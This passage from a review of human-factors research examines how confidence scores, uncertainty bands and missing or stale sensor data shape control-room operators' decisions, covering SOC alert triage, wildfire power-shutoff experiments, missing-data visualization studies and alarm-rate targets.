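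It is hard to say how much of this was due to the level of detail, because the group shown step scores also got an explanation. Their scores appeared in a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, while the single score appeared as a bar. Still, the drop in checking is a concern for control rooms, where an operator may mistake a detailed breakdown of an alert for a finished investigation and skip the phone call that would have settled the matter.

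### A security-alert study with simulated analysts

Analysts in security operations centers (SOCs) watch computer networks for attacks. Like infrastructure operators, they face many false alarms, and a miss can do serious harm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) compares showing analysts no confidence score, a misaligned score, or a calibrated score with advice that reflects how harmful each kind of mistake is.

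The study used fixed rules in place of analysts and ran them on a public dataset of network traffic, with two detection models. It set the penalty for a missed attack at 10 units and for a false alarm at 1. If p is the probability that an alert is a real attack, passing it on for investigation is worthwhile when 10p exceeds 1 − p. The threshold is therefore 1/11, or 9.1%. This is another form of the cost-loss rule.

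| Detection model | Display | Rule that stood in for the analyst | Attacks missed | False alarms passed on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No score | Pass on at 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| | Misaligned score | Pass on at 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| | Cost-based advice | Pass on at 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | No score | Pass on at 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
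| | Misaligned score | Pass on at 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| | Cost-based advice | Pass on at 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The simulation assumes that analysts who see a raw score wait for 70%, and that analysts who see the advice always follow it. The results therefore show the value of a threshold that fits the costs, but they are not evidence that showing a score changes anyone's behavior. Even under these assumptions, the misaligned score cost slightly less than no score when the model was a random forest. The third display also has a safety rule that passes on any alert scored between 45% and 55%, even if it falls below the threshold. The rule can never take effect, because all those scores are above the 9.1% threshold.

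Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a trial in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts with all three displays. Real analysts may well follow the advice less closely than the simulated ones, as students did in the salting game.

### Calibrated trust or better decisions

Many researchers want confidence displays to produce calibrated trust, meaning that people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both kinds of failure in cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of correct AI answers that the person rejects.

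The best argument for this aim is that a person who knows when to follow the model gets the most from both their own knowledge and the model's. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, call calibrated trust a necessary condition for the best decision. They measure how far a team falls short by

T = (total reward from the best possible decisions) − (total reward from the actual decisions)

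They also built an algorithm that learns whose opinion to follow in which circumstances. On data from earlier experiments, it increased rewards by 10% to 38%, but they did not test it on people making live decisions. Their formula also measures more than trust, because T rises when the operator and the model make the same mistake, even though trusting one more and the other less would not have helped.

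*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) illustrates the case against focusing on trust with a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the answer, but asking which path was shorter was the wrong question, because waiting, turning back or asking someone experienced were also options. Similarly, an operator could trust a 20% exceedance probability as much as it deserves and never ask whether a crew could patrol the ridge instead.

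Benk and Sokol accept calibrated trust as an aim when the options, outcomes and goals are known. They are also wary of replacing it with a purely mathematical standard. They report that Guo and colleagues (2024) judge reliance against an ideal decision maker with known losses, and that Hullman and colleagues (2025) show that experiments often specify the decision too loosely. Benk and Sokol argue that such a standard works only after someone has settled what the decision is about.

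For a decision with agreed costs, such as whether to shut off one line, the quality of the decision is the better test of a display. In the photograph experiments, the warnings and feedback lowered people's trust in a miscalibrated AI without significantly improving their answers, so measuring only trust would have made them look successful. Measures of reliance still help explain what went wrong. Confidence scores that were too high and scores that were too low reduced accuracy by similar amounts but for opposite reasons, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

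### Flagging unreliable forecasts of a hydrogen leak

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies several of these methods in a framework for control rooms that oversee the fueling of ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. If it leaks, seven neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, and the framework flags the result as unreliable if their estimates differ widely. A second model then forecasts how the gas will spread, with a range for each location.

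The framework also checks its inputs. An "input guard" checks for missing values, wrong formats and signals that have gone flat, so it would catch something like the frozen wind gauge. A monitor checks for readings unlike the training data. The framework only advises the operator. A separate system without AI stops the fueling if the sensors detect hydrogen at the 4% limit.

The networks severely underestimated leaks above one gram per second because their training data included few of them. The second model takes the estimated leak rate as given, so its ranges leave out this error. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the framework would understate the hazard for the worst leaks. Using the estimated leak rate instead of the true one raised the average forecast error from 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen, which is large compared with a limit of 4%.

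Flehmig and colleagues describe the ranges as both well calibrated and conservative, but "conservative" is more accurate, because the 50% range contained 88% of the measured concentrations and the 95% range contained 99%. Ranges that are too wide are safer than ones that are too narrow, but less useful. The 95% range was 12.8 percentage points wide on average, more than three times the 4% limit. Unless the ranges are much narrower at low concentrations, an operator often couldn't tell whether the gas was likely to reach the limit.

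The paper reports no test with operators. Its data came from 32 experiments and simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 meters long, not in a ship. The input guard and the monitor, the parts of the framework that would reveal a dead sensor, still exist only as designs.

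## Experiments on showing missing and excluded data

When software detects a dead sensor, the display has to show this to the operator. It can leave a gap in place of the reading or fill the gap with an estimate, and it can add a mark or a note to either. Alsufyani, Forshaw and Fernstad (2024), in *Visualization of missing data*, surveyed 25 papers on such displays, of which only six were evaluations. Most of the experiments test how people read incomplete charts of past data, not how they act on an incomplete forecast.

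### Gaps drawn as zero, left blank or explained

In one of the first user studies, Eaton, Plaisant and Drizd (2005) tested three kinds of line graph on 30 people. The first drew missing values as zero, the second left a gap in the line, and the third left a gap and added an icon at the next available point to give the reason. According to Alsufyani and colleagues, participants could fail to notice the missing data when it was drawn as zeros, and some who did notice a gap still drew general conclusions from the partial data. Participants preferred the graph that gave a reason.

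However, *Where's My Data?* (Song and Szafir, 2018) reports that Eaton and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, and that people were confident even when critical data was missing. Their experiment had about ten people per design, so it could have detected only a large difference. It is stronger evidence that people overlook missing data than that any of these designs helps them notice it.

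The harm from a false zero also depends on the quantity being measured. An operator would probably question a pipeline pressure that dropped to zero in one step, but a wind speed of zero looks like calm weather.

*Effects of Visualizing Missing Data* (Andreasson and Riveiro, 2014) compared three ways of showing missing data to people making decisions: an empty space, a fuzzy area, and an empty space with an explanation that values were missing. People made the most risky choices with the explained empty space, and were significantly more confident with it than with the fuzzy area. Andreasson and Riveiro suggest that confidence and risk-taking may be related.

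One possible reason is that an explanation makes a problem seem dealt with, even though a note that the ridge station is offline gives the operator no information about the wind there. But counting risky choices can't show whether the explanation made decisions worse, because the riskier choice is sometimes correct. Leaving the ridge line on, for example, is the riskier option, but it is correct when the chance of damaging wind is below 15%.

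### Filling in the missing points

Song and Szafir separated how the software estimates a missing value from how the chart draws it, which earlier studies had mixed together. Their line graphs showed the number of tweets in each minute of an hour. They removed up to 30% of the 60 points at random and replaced them with zeros, the average of the remaining points, or values on a straight line between the neighboring points (linear interpolation). They then drew the result in seven ways.

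Among people recruited online, 66 judged which half-hour had more tweets on average, and 80 judged which had the larger overall rate of change. They also rated how complete and reliable the data seemed, on scales from 1 to 7. Song and Szafir combined these ratings into a score for perceived quality. The table gives the results for four of the designs.

| How the chart drew missing points | Perceived quality, averages | Correct answers, averages | Perceived quality, trends | Correct answers, trends |
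|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with error bar, line connected | 4.53 | 76.5% | 4.85 | 64.9% |
| Estimate and adjoining line in color | 4.30 | 77.0% | 4.76 | 61.6% |
| Estimate with error bar, line broken | 3.85 | 76.0% | 4.06 | 63.6% |
| Left out | 3.60 | 74.0% | 4.19 | 62.6% |

The design significantly changed how good the data seemed but not how accurately people answered. An unbroken line seems to matter a lot, since the first two designs marked the estimates with error bars or color and still got high ratings. Breaking the line lowered the ratings even when the chart showed the same estimates and error bars. Confidence followed a similar pattern.

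The method used to estimate missing values affected accuracy when people compared averages. They were right 81% of the time with linear interpolation, 77% with the average of the remaining points and 71% with zeros. They rated the methods' quality in the same order, at 4.43, 4.24 and 3.77, so they had some sense of which estimates were better. Drawing style had a larger effect on perceived quality but made no significant difference to accuracy. Quality ratings differed by 0.93 points between the connected error bars and the chart that left points out, compared with 0.66 points between the best and worst estimation methods.

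The results for zeros are the most worrying because a continuous line made a poor estimate look better without helping people read the chart more accurately. People rated the data at 4.09 when the chart connected the zeros to the rest of the line and gave them error bars, and at 3.50 when it broke the line. Accuracy was about 70% in both cases.

Linear interpolation needs a reading on each side of the gap, so it would not work for the ridge station if the station is still down. The software would have to use the last value, the neighboring stations or a model instead. An operator who has seen gaps in old data filled smoothly and accurately could easily expect the estimate for the current hour to be more accurate than it is.

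The experiment also did not test the most dangerous display, a substituted value with no mark. Every design that filled a gap marked the estimate, and a tutorial had told people that the software had guessed some of the values. Song and Szafir scored the answers against the remaining data, with and without the estimates, but not against the complete data, so the experiment can't show whether people trusted the estimates too much.

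### Choosing stocks with incomplete data

In *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2021), 18 graduate students each chose a portfolio from 81 anonymous stocks, using an interactive scatterplot and talking through their reasoning. The researchers had deleted some of the data. For nine students, the plot hid any stock that was missing either of the two displayed values, and a line of text gave the number of hidden stocks. The other nine saw an estimate of the missing value with an error bar, based on the three most similar stocks.

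Students who saw the estimates tended to keep to their original plan and said they were confident in their choices. Those in the other group often had to change plans because they couldn't make the comparisons they wanted. Six of the nine had trouble working out which stocks or values were missing. A count of missing items was not enough, and an operator who reads "11 of 12 stations reporting" may also have trouble working out which station is missing.

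The estimates did not make the task significantly more demanding or frustrating, though a study of 18 people could easily miss a difference. Five students across both groups wanted details of the missing data only on request. Four of the participants who saw error bars wanted them to show a 95% interval.

The study didn't measure whether either group chose better stocks, so the students' confidence may not have been justified. One reason to doubt it is that they checked estimates by whether they followed the overall trend, and an average of similar stocks will tend to do that whether or not it is right. Similarly, if software estimates the wind on the ridge from stations in the valley, the estimate will agree with those stations, and an operator who takes this as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice.

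### When the missing data follows a pattern

Song and Szafir removed points at random, so the remaining points still represented the full data fairly. But infrastructure outages often have a pattern. For example, if a wind gauge fails in gales, its record will contain too few gales.

In *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations of Data*, Sarma, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested 202 people with scatterplots in which 30% or 50% of the observations were incomplete and the missing values were linked to a category in the data. In one of their illustrations, the trend line has a slope of 0.32 in the full data but 0.13 if the chart drops the incomplete observations. Filling in the missing values raises it to 0.30.

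People estimated averages and trends from charts that left out incomplete observations, showed a single estimate for each missing value, or showed the estimate's uncertainty in one of four ways. Showing uncertainty reduced bias (systematic error) in people's estimates of averages, but may also have made their answers less consistent. For trends, only an animation that cycled through possible values seemed likely to help, and the effect was uncertain.

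For averages, people were most confident when the chart left out the incomplete observations, although this display gave the more biased answers. *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025), which reuses data from Sarma and colleagues, puts the chance that an average participant would rate their confidence at 3 or more out of 5 at 64% with this display, 52% with single estimates, and lower still when the chart showed uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues had expected people to be most confident with single estimates.

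In Song and Szafir's experiment, leaving points out reduced participants' confidence. The type of chart may explain this apparent contradiction. A missing point breaks a line graph, but a scatterplot with missing points has fewer dots and can look complete. Utilities use both kinds of display. A station that stops reporting leaves a gap in a chart of the last 24 hours, but on a map of wind speeds it may leave only an empty patch of hillside, where an operator might not expect a station anyway.

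### Whether missing data should lower confidence

Data seems better when missing values are filled in with smooth lines than when they are left as visible gaps. Although missing data can be a reason for less confidence, Song and Szafir argue that displays should not always show gaps. Lowering perceived quality may be a mistake, they argue, when the software can estimate the missing values closely or when doubts would slow down a low-stakes decision.

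How the operator should react depends on how much information the forecast has lost. If a neighboring station gives nearly the same readings as the ridge station, losing the ridge station might raise the variance of the forecast error only from 16 to 18. The chance of a gust above 45 mph would then rise from 10.6% to 11.9%, and the operator should still leave the line on. If no other station can replace the ridge station, the chance rises to 20.2%, as in the earlier example, and the operator should shut it off.

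The chart of ridge wind could have the same gap in both cases. A good display would lower the operator's confidence a little in the first case and a lot in the second. A gap that alarms the operator would therefore be misleading in the first case, as would a smooth estimate that reassures the operator in the second. To test whether confidence follows accuracy, researchers would have to vary both the accuracy of the estimates and the design of the display. In Song and Szafir's experiment, which comes closest to this, confidence depended partly on accuracy and partly on whether the line was continuous.

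### Noticing what isn't there

People generally notice the presence of a feature more easily than its absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026), in *Making Absence Visible*, studied this effect with 100 people online. Participants compared a bar chart, such as one country's energy sources, with either several other examples or one overall average. They described how the chart compared, then answered a question about what seemed missing or very small.

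Participants noticed far more missing categories after the question. They also noticed more when they could compare several examples than when they had only the average. The question's large effect is not surprising, since people then knew what to look for and saw the chart a second time. Ben Shoshan and colleagues also stress that their data was complete, so a missing nuclear category meant that a country had no nuclear power, not that nobody had recorded its output.

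Still, the finding that missing information is easy to overlook without a reminder probably applies to sensors too. A display could list every source the forecast normally uses, including any that have failed. The operator would then see "ridge station: no data" instead of having to remember that the ridge has a station.

### Online volunteers and control-room operators

Alsufyani and colleagues describe none of the six evaluations in their survey as a test with control-room operators. They call for evaluations in more realistic settings, and a year later *To Measure What Isn't There* (Fernstad, Alsufyani and colleagues, 2025) still listed realism as a challenge for the field.

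The tasks were also much simpler than an operator's job. Song and Szafir paid people a dollar to judge 87 static charts, each with one series of data. They asked for quick answers but set no deadline, and Song and colleagues encouraged their students to take as long as they liked. An operator during a windstorm may have to watch dozens of feeds and decide within a few minutes.

Volunteers in several of the experiments also knew beforehand that data would be missing. An operator may have no reason to suspect that a feed has failed, so unmarked gaps and estimates could have larger effects in a control room than in these studies. But operators know their own network, and one who knows that the ridge is usually windier than the valley may reject an estimate that a volunteer would accept.

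Turner's bachelor's thesis, *A Study on the Impact of Uncertainties on the Analytical Process* (2023), used a task closer to forecasting. People predicted temperature and precipitation in Colorado from a dashboard with some of its data missing. Their predictions became less accurate as more data went missing at random, though the correlation was weak, and they were also less accurate when the missing data followed a pattern. The participants included Turner's friends and family. They also made their own forecasts, whereas an operator usually receives one made by a model.

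### Four questions about an absent source

An operator may want to know whether a data source is missing, why, for how long, and how much worse the forecast is without it. The experiments mostly concern the first question.

| Question | Possible message for the ridge line | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|
| Is a source absent? | Ridge station: no data | Gaps, colors, notes and error bars, in most of the experiments |
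| Why? | Radio link failed | Icons giving a reason, in the study by Eaton and colleagues |
| Since when? | Last reading at 2:10 a.m. | Nothing directly, though a gap in a line graph shows when data is missing |
| How much does the forecast suffer? | Typical error now 6 mph, normally 4 mph | Nothing directly, though some error bars showed the uncertainty of the missing value |

The reason for a gap affects what the operator should do. A failed radio link may call for a repair crew, while a station that a meteorologist has excluded for reading too low needs no urgent action. Software can't always identify the reason, but past records may help. Fernstad and colleagues propose several measures for finding patterns in missing data. One compares how often two sources are missing together with how often that would happen by chance:

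P(A and B missing) − P(A missing) × P(B missing)

If two stations are each down 5% of the time and fail independently, both should be down at once 0.25% of the time. If both are down at once 4% of the time, they probably share a weak point, such as a radio mast.

Another measure checks whether a source tends to fail in particular conditions. Suppose the wind in the valley is above 30 mph in 5% of all hours, but in 45% of the hours when the ridge station is down. The measure adds the differences between the two distributions and divides by two:

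(|0.05 − 0.45| + |0.95 − 0.55|) / 2 = 0.40

A score of 0 would mean that the ridge station's outages are unrelated to wind in the valley, and the maximum is 1. A score of 0.40 is a warning that the station tends to fail when the operator most needs it. Fernstad and colleagues demonstrate the measures on data from a study of how people walk, so their use for weather stations is untested.

When a source is excluded, the display could still show its reading. This could help an operator notice that a filter for sudden jumps had rejected a real gust, but it could also lead the operator to believe a faulty gauge that the filter was right to reject. *Toward Systematic Considerations of Missingness in Visual Analytics* (2021), a conceptual paper with no experiment, treats data that analysts left out of their selection as a separate kind of missing data and suggests that displays show which data was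 used. None of the experiments above tested sources that a person or a filter had excluded.

The same paper uses the term "disguised missing" for a value that is present but false, such as a default birthday on a form. A stale value is one example. The closest equivalent in these experiments is the zeros in the study by Eaton and colleagues. A frozen reading would probably be harder to spot than a zero because it was correct when it arrived. Showing the time of the last reading may not help if the system keeps receiving the frozen value with a new timestamp. A message such as "unchanged for six hours" might work better, but these experiments did not test messages about the age of a reading.

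The effect on the forecast is the hardest of the four to show, and it matters most for the decision. An error bar on the missing reading doesn't show this effect, because even a very uncertain reading may hardly change the forecast if other stations supply the same information. If developers have estimated the effect by hiding the station's readings in past cases, the display could add a line to the alert: "20% chance of exceeding 45 mph. Ridge station missing; errors are typically 50% larger without it." Some operators might then mentally widen the forecast range, although the 20% already accounts for the larger error. Developers would need to test the wording for this mistake before control rooms used it.

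## Trials with professional operators and forecasters

People who decide on real power shutoffs may read a forecast differently from online volunteers. Few trials have tested this, and some had hardly any participants. In the most informative one, experienced grid operators worked through a mock version of the ridge line case and decided whether an uncertain wind forecast justified shutting off a circuit.

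In a real shutoff, an incident commander interprets the grid and weather data. The US Department of Energy funded Pacific Science & Engineering to study this work with a utility and assess how well the displays supported it. The department notes that the engineers who develop such systems are typically unfamiliar with what their users need to know, which could lead to late or flawed decisions.

### Four experiments on a mock power shutoff

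In *Decisions in the Balance*, participants saw wind speed forecasts and decided whether to shut down an electrical circuit to reduce wildfire risk. The researchers varied the chance that the wind would cross a critical limit and showed the same forecasts in different formats. The first experiment compared 15 kinds of chart and five kinds of text. The second used only charts and let participants choose which ones to view, and the third let them combine several. The fourth tested whether the results held for professional grid operators with experience of real shutoffs.

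Decisions varied from chart to chart mainly because participants relied on simple visual cues, such as how wide the uncertainty looked and whether any part of it crossed the limit. They relied on these cues even when they could choose or combine charts. Letting each operator pick a chart is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and two operators at a shift change could reach opposite decisions because they viewed the same forecast in different charts.

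The professionals chose to shut off the circuit more readily than the other participants, but the same visual cues influenced them.

### How the edge of a band becomes a decision

The payments in a related study show what it can cost to follow these cues. Fygenson and colleagues asked members of the public to play a grid operator who should shut off a circuit if the risk of wind above 50 mph was too high. The payments matched those in the wildfire cabin task: 5 cents for a correct decision, a 2-cent charge for each shutoff and a 10-cent loss for leaving the circuit on when the wind crossed the limit. If *p* is the chance of crossing, the average result of each choice, in cents, is

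leave on: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

shut off: 5p − 2

The two are equal when *p* is 0.35, the same break-even point as in the cabin task. Fygenson and colleagues used only 50% bands. The last column of the table shows where a 95% band would lie. The wind has a 2.5% chance of exceeding the top of that band.

| Chance of crossing 50 mph | Average result, leave on | Average result, shut off | 50% band | 95% band |
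|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.25 cents | −1.75 cents | Below the limit | Crosses it |
| 25% | +1.25 cents | −0.75 cents | Just touches it | Crosses it |
| 50% | −2.50 cents | +0.50 cents | Crosses it | Crosses it |
| 75% | −6.25 cents | +1.75 cents | Crosses it | Crosses it |

Someone who shuts off the circuit whenever the band goes above the limit would make the better choice in every row with the 50% band. With the 95% band, they would shut it off at a 5% risk and give up an average of 6 cents each time.

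According to Fygenson and colleagues, earlier research found that a 50% band supports the best decisions in this task. That result depends on the game's payments. On the ridge line, where the break-even point is 15%, following the edge of a 50% band led to the wrong choice once the station failed. Doing well in the game is therefore not enough reason for a utility to adopt the 50% band.

The width of a band can mislead people even more than its edge. When the central forecast is already above the limit, a wider band means a lower chance of crossing it, as in the example of the lost ridge station. An operator who treats a wide band as a sign of danger would then worry more as the risk fell.

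### Whether the professionals were too cautious

The operators' caution may be reasonable. An operator who shuts off the circuit at a 15% risk loses money in a game where the break-even point is 35%, but 15% may be a sensible threshold at work. A student with no sense of the damage a wildfire does could easily score higher. Professionals may also have brought worse habits from work, such as choosing the option for which they expect less blame, and a count of shutoffs can't distinguish between these explanations.

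Neither explanation justifies reacting to the width of the drawing, because an operator should accept the same level of risk whichever chart shows the forecast.

### Looking at one forecast at a time

Operators often see forecasts one after another as different models finish running. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making* (2024), Matzen, Stites and colleagues studied this with 192 people recruited online. The study is part of a program at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center. According to its web page, *Wildfire Electric Grid Resilience*, the program's research on displays aims to improve decisions in grid operation and planning.

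Each participant made 34 shutoff decisions. Each decision began with one line showing how the wind speed might change over the next hour, and participants could click to add up to 19 more. The instructions explained that if 5 of the 20 lines crossed 50 mph, the chance of crossing was 25%. Some people saw the lines in random order. For the others, the first line was the highest, the lowest or the one closest to the average. Some groups could add lines for free, apart from a half-second wait, and the others paid one cent per line.

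When extra lines were free, people typically looked at five or six before deciding, and at more when the outcome was less clear. The order of the lines made no difference to their decisions, but people who saw a fixed order had an advantage because their first three lines always included the highest and lowest. Six lines in random order are less reliable. If 5 of the 20 lines cross the limit, a random six will miss all of them 13% of the time.

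When extra forecast lines cost a cent, people were much more likely to guess from the first one, and they made worse decisions if that line was the highest or lowest. For example, if only one of 20 lines crosses the limit, someone who sees the highest line first and stops there has seen the only forecast of trouble. The lowest line is just as misleading if the other 19 cross.

The charge stood for the time and money a utility spends to get more data, such as by running another model. But Matzen and colleagues warn that online participants have very different incentives from people making real decisions. An operator worried about a wildfire would probably try harder to get a second forecast than a participant trying to save a cent. The experiment is better evidence for showing several forecasts together from the start, since their order can do little harm if nobody has to ask for the second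 one.

The forecasts were also simpler than real ones. In pilot tests, some people were unsure what to do when a line rose briefly above 50 mph, so the researchers mostly used forecasts that stayed above the limit after crossing it. Gusts on a ridge do cross a limit briefly, so a real display would have to make clear whether a short crossing counts.

### Adding the forecaster's confidence

A band shows the spread of outcomes, but a forecaster may have doubts about the forecast that the band leaves out, for example because the model ignores the time of year. Fygenson and colleagues tested displays that show both the spread and the forecaster's confidence. This confidence was a human judgment, so it isn't quite the same as model confidence, but it has a similar role in the display.

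In the first experiment, 296 people each judged 36 charts. Some charts had a caption saying that expert forecasters had high or low confidence in the forecast, and the others had no caption. The high-confidence caption made almost no difference. With the low-confidence caption, people shut off the circuit more often when the chance of crossing was 25%, but less often when it was 50% or 75%.

Part of this pattern could come from sensible reasoning. If low confidence means that the true spread is wider than the band suggests, the chance of crossing moves towards 50%. Making the spread 50% wider would turn a 25% chance into 33% and a 75% chance into 67%. However, these changes do not move the chance across the 35% break-even point, so they should not have changed the decision. The captions also did not affect the outcomes in the game, which followed the probabilities in the charts.

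The result at 50% and 75% is more worrying for a control room. Fygenson and colleagues suggest that a statement of low confidence can "temper readers' decisions", and in these cases it made people less willing to take a clearly worthwhile precaution. An operator who sees "low confidence" next to a strong alert could likewise treat it as a reason to wait, although the low confidence may just mean that the wind could be even stronger than forecast.

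Two more experiments, each with just over 300 people, replaced the plain caption with visual cues. One added icons below the chart, and the other changed the band's color, transparency or edge blur. Most of these cues had about the same effect as the caption. People often made the same decisions at "medium" confidence as at high confidence, so a display may need only two levels.

The colors ran from green for high confidence to red for low confidence, and participants associated them more with danger than with uncertainty. Fygenson and colleagues say designers could use this association to emphasize danger. In a control room it seems more likely to cause mistakes, because light wind forecast by a doubtful model would appear in red and a dangerous gale forecast by a trusted model would appear in green.

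The blurred edge had a similar problem. Its haze was darkest when confidence was low, and people shut off the circuit more often when a low-risk forecast had this dark haze. They may have taken the haze as a warning. Text avoids this confusion and takes little space, so it is the safer default unless a utility has tested a picture with its own operators.

### The wind-power forecasting games

To find out what stops the power industry from using uncertainty forecasts, the International Energy Agency's wind program and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Germany designed a game around a typical decision. Players receive forecasts of the next day's output from a wind farm whose turbines may shut down in very strong wind.

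The first version, in 2020, used an offshore wind farm. The organizers introduced it at a workshop of the wind program and then opened it to the public. By the time it closed, 105 people had played. A second version, in 2021 and 2022, moved the wind farm to complex terrain, where hills and valleys make the local wind harder to predict. The games used probabilistic forecasts and three independent single-value forecasts.

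A possible shutdown is a good test of an uncertainty display because the average forecast is an outcome that won't happen. Suppose a 100-megawatt wind farm has an 80% chance of running at full power and a 20% chance of shutting down. The average is 80 megawatts, but the farm will produce either 100 or nothing. Showing three single forecasts can also hide the risk. If each independently has a 20% chance of predicting the shutdown, all three will predict full power 51% of the time. A player who takes their agreement as proof of safety will be badly wrong on some of those days.

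The 105 players are not a sample of control-room operators. The workshop would have attracted people who already work on wind forecasting, and the game was then open to anyone. This group probably includes more people who are comfortable with probabilities than an ordinary control room does. If the players struggled with a display, operators might well struggle too, but the players' success would be weaker evidence that operators could use it. The game also involves planning for the next day, which allows more time to think than an alert during a storm.

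### Decision aids in simulated control rooms

Working in a simulated control room is closer to an operator's job than using a web page, but the room is expensive to build and operators are hard to recruit. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has used its Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center (EIOC) for tests of this kind. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Advanced Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools*, Greitzer, Dauenhauer and colleagues (2009) assessed four tools and proposed ways to test them in realistic scenarios. *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC*, published later that year, describes experiments on how two of the tools affected decisions.

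One of the two shows the results of contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of a line or generator and checks whether the rest of the grid could withstand it. An operator could easily confuse this with a forecast. A line shown in red can mean that losing it would overload other lines, even if that line is unlikely to fail.

The other tool, a state estimator, combines measurements with a model of the network to calculate voltages and power flows, and can often do so where no sensor is reporting. Much of what an operator sees from it may therefore be estimated. Experiments on the tool's overall effect on decisions can't show whether operators notice which values are estimates, so they don't establish how best to mark a substituted value.

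The laboratory has also tried out a machine-learning adviser that goes further than a forecast alert. When contingency analysis finds a problem, the adviser recommends a sequence of control actions to fix it. The experiment aimed to reproduce how operators make decisions on the job, but it had only one pilot participant. A recommended sequence doesn't in itself show the software's confidence or whether another option was almost as good. The road-salting experiments suggest that people make better decisions when they see a probability as well as advice, but one participant is too few to tell whether this holds for grid operators.

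### Small samples and small stakes

A pilot with one person can reveal faults in the software or the instructions, but it has a 50% chance of missing a problem that affects half of all operators. With five participants, that chance falls to about 3%.

Measuring how a display changes decisions takes many more people. If 8 of 12 operators shut off a line, the true share among similar operators could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%. *Decisions in the Balance* reduced this problem by having each participant use several displays, which kept the comparison fair because a cautious person was cautious with all of them. This design makes differences between displays easier to detect, but it doesn't make operators from one or two utilities representative of the whole industry.

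Operators are hard to recruit, so it makes sense to begin with volunteers. Fygenson and colleagues justify testing the public by saying that they wanted to compare displays, not measure how well experts decide. The results from professional operators support this choice, since the charts affected both groups similarly. A utility could therefore use an inexpensive online test to find out which of two charts makes people more cautious. It would still need to test its own operators to find out how often they would cut the power, because the professionals tolerated much less risk than the public did.

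Participants also had little money at stake. In the first experiment by Fygenson and colleagues, the median participant earned a bonus of 88 cents, while a player who always made the better choice would have earned about 93 cents on average. In a real shutoff, a mistake can leave a town without power or start a fire, and the operator may have to explain the decision to a regulator. Higher stakes could make people study the forecast more carefully, or make them quicker to act on any sign of danger. The operators' caution in a mock task suggests that they brought some of these concerns with them, even though their mistakes could not cut off anyone's power.

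Mock tasks also leave out much of what operators know. An operator may remember that a certain gauge reads low in a north wind, or that a crew can reach the ridge in 20 minutes. This knowledge helps little with an invented circuit, so professionals and volunteers may have had similar results partly because the task gave the professionals few ways to do better.

Professionals' local knowledge would matter most when the forecast is faulty, which the online shutoff experiments did not test. Matzen and colleagues always picked the actual wind from one of the 20 forecast lines, and Fygenson and colleagues matched the outcomes to the stated probabilities. The forecasts were therefore calibrated by design, and no weather station failed. A professional who can question a narrow forecast band because a ridge station is reporting unusually calm wind would have had no chance to show that skill.

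## Alarm logs, observation and interviews in working control rooms and hospitals

Operators in a working control room can use the local knowledge that mock tasks leave out, but they have to notice a forecast alert among hundreds of other signals. Alarm logs record how many signals arrive. To learn how people deal with them, researchers watch operators at work, track their eye movements and ask what they want from their screens.

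### Targets for alarm rates

Most industrial alarm-rate targets come from two documents written for process plants such as refineries. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compares the targets in the standard and the guide's third edition. Each operator console should average about one alarm every ten minutes over the long run, and more than two in that time is poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the reading start to recover. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017) gives similar daily limits, with 150 alarms considered acceptable and 300 the most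 an operator can manage.

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A console should be in flood less than 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. Floods need a separate target because a long quiet period can keep the average low even when a flood has occurred. *Facts at your Fingertips*, in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, gives an example in which the average of 16.5 alarms an hour was below the action limit of 18, although the rate was unacceptable for significant periods. In badly performing plants, alarms commonly peak above 250 in ten minutes, an average of more than one every 2.4 seconds.

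Ten minutes per alarm is a reasonable guess for a slowly overheating tank, but a grid operator can open a breaker in seconds and may spend hours on a fire shutoff. The Safety Centre warns that industries unlike large process plants need to adjust the targets.

Forecast alerts could use up much of this allowance. In the earlier arithmetic, an operator responsible for 50 lines received about 80 alerts a day, more than half the acceptable load before counting any ordinary alarms. Bhatt and colleagues treat an alarm as something that needs a response within 30 minutes, so a utility could move alerts about a storm four days away to a separate screen. Those alerts would no longer count towards the allowance, but operators would still need the same time to read them.

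### Alarm counts from two grid control rooms

Bhatt and colleagues present 181 days of alarms from one switching desk at FirstEnergy, a US utility. The desk received 275,565 alarms and missed the targets by a wide margin.

| Measure | Target | FirstEnergy desk |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 150, at most 300 | 786 on average, 6,467 on the worst day |
| Time in flood | Under 1% | 26.3% |
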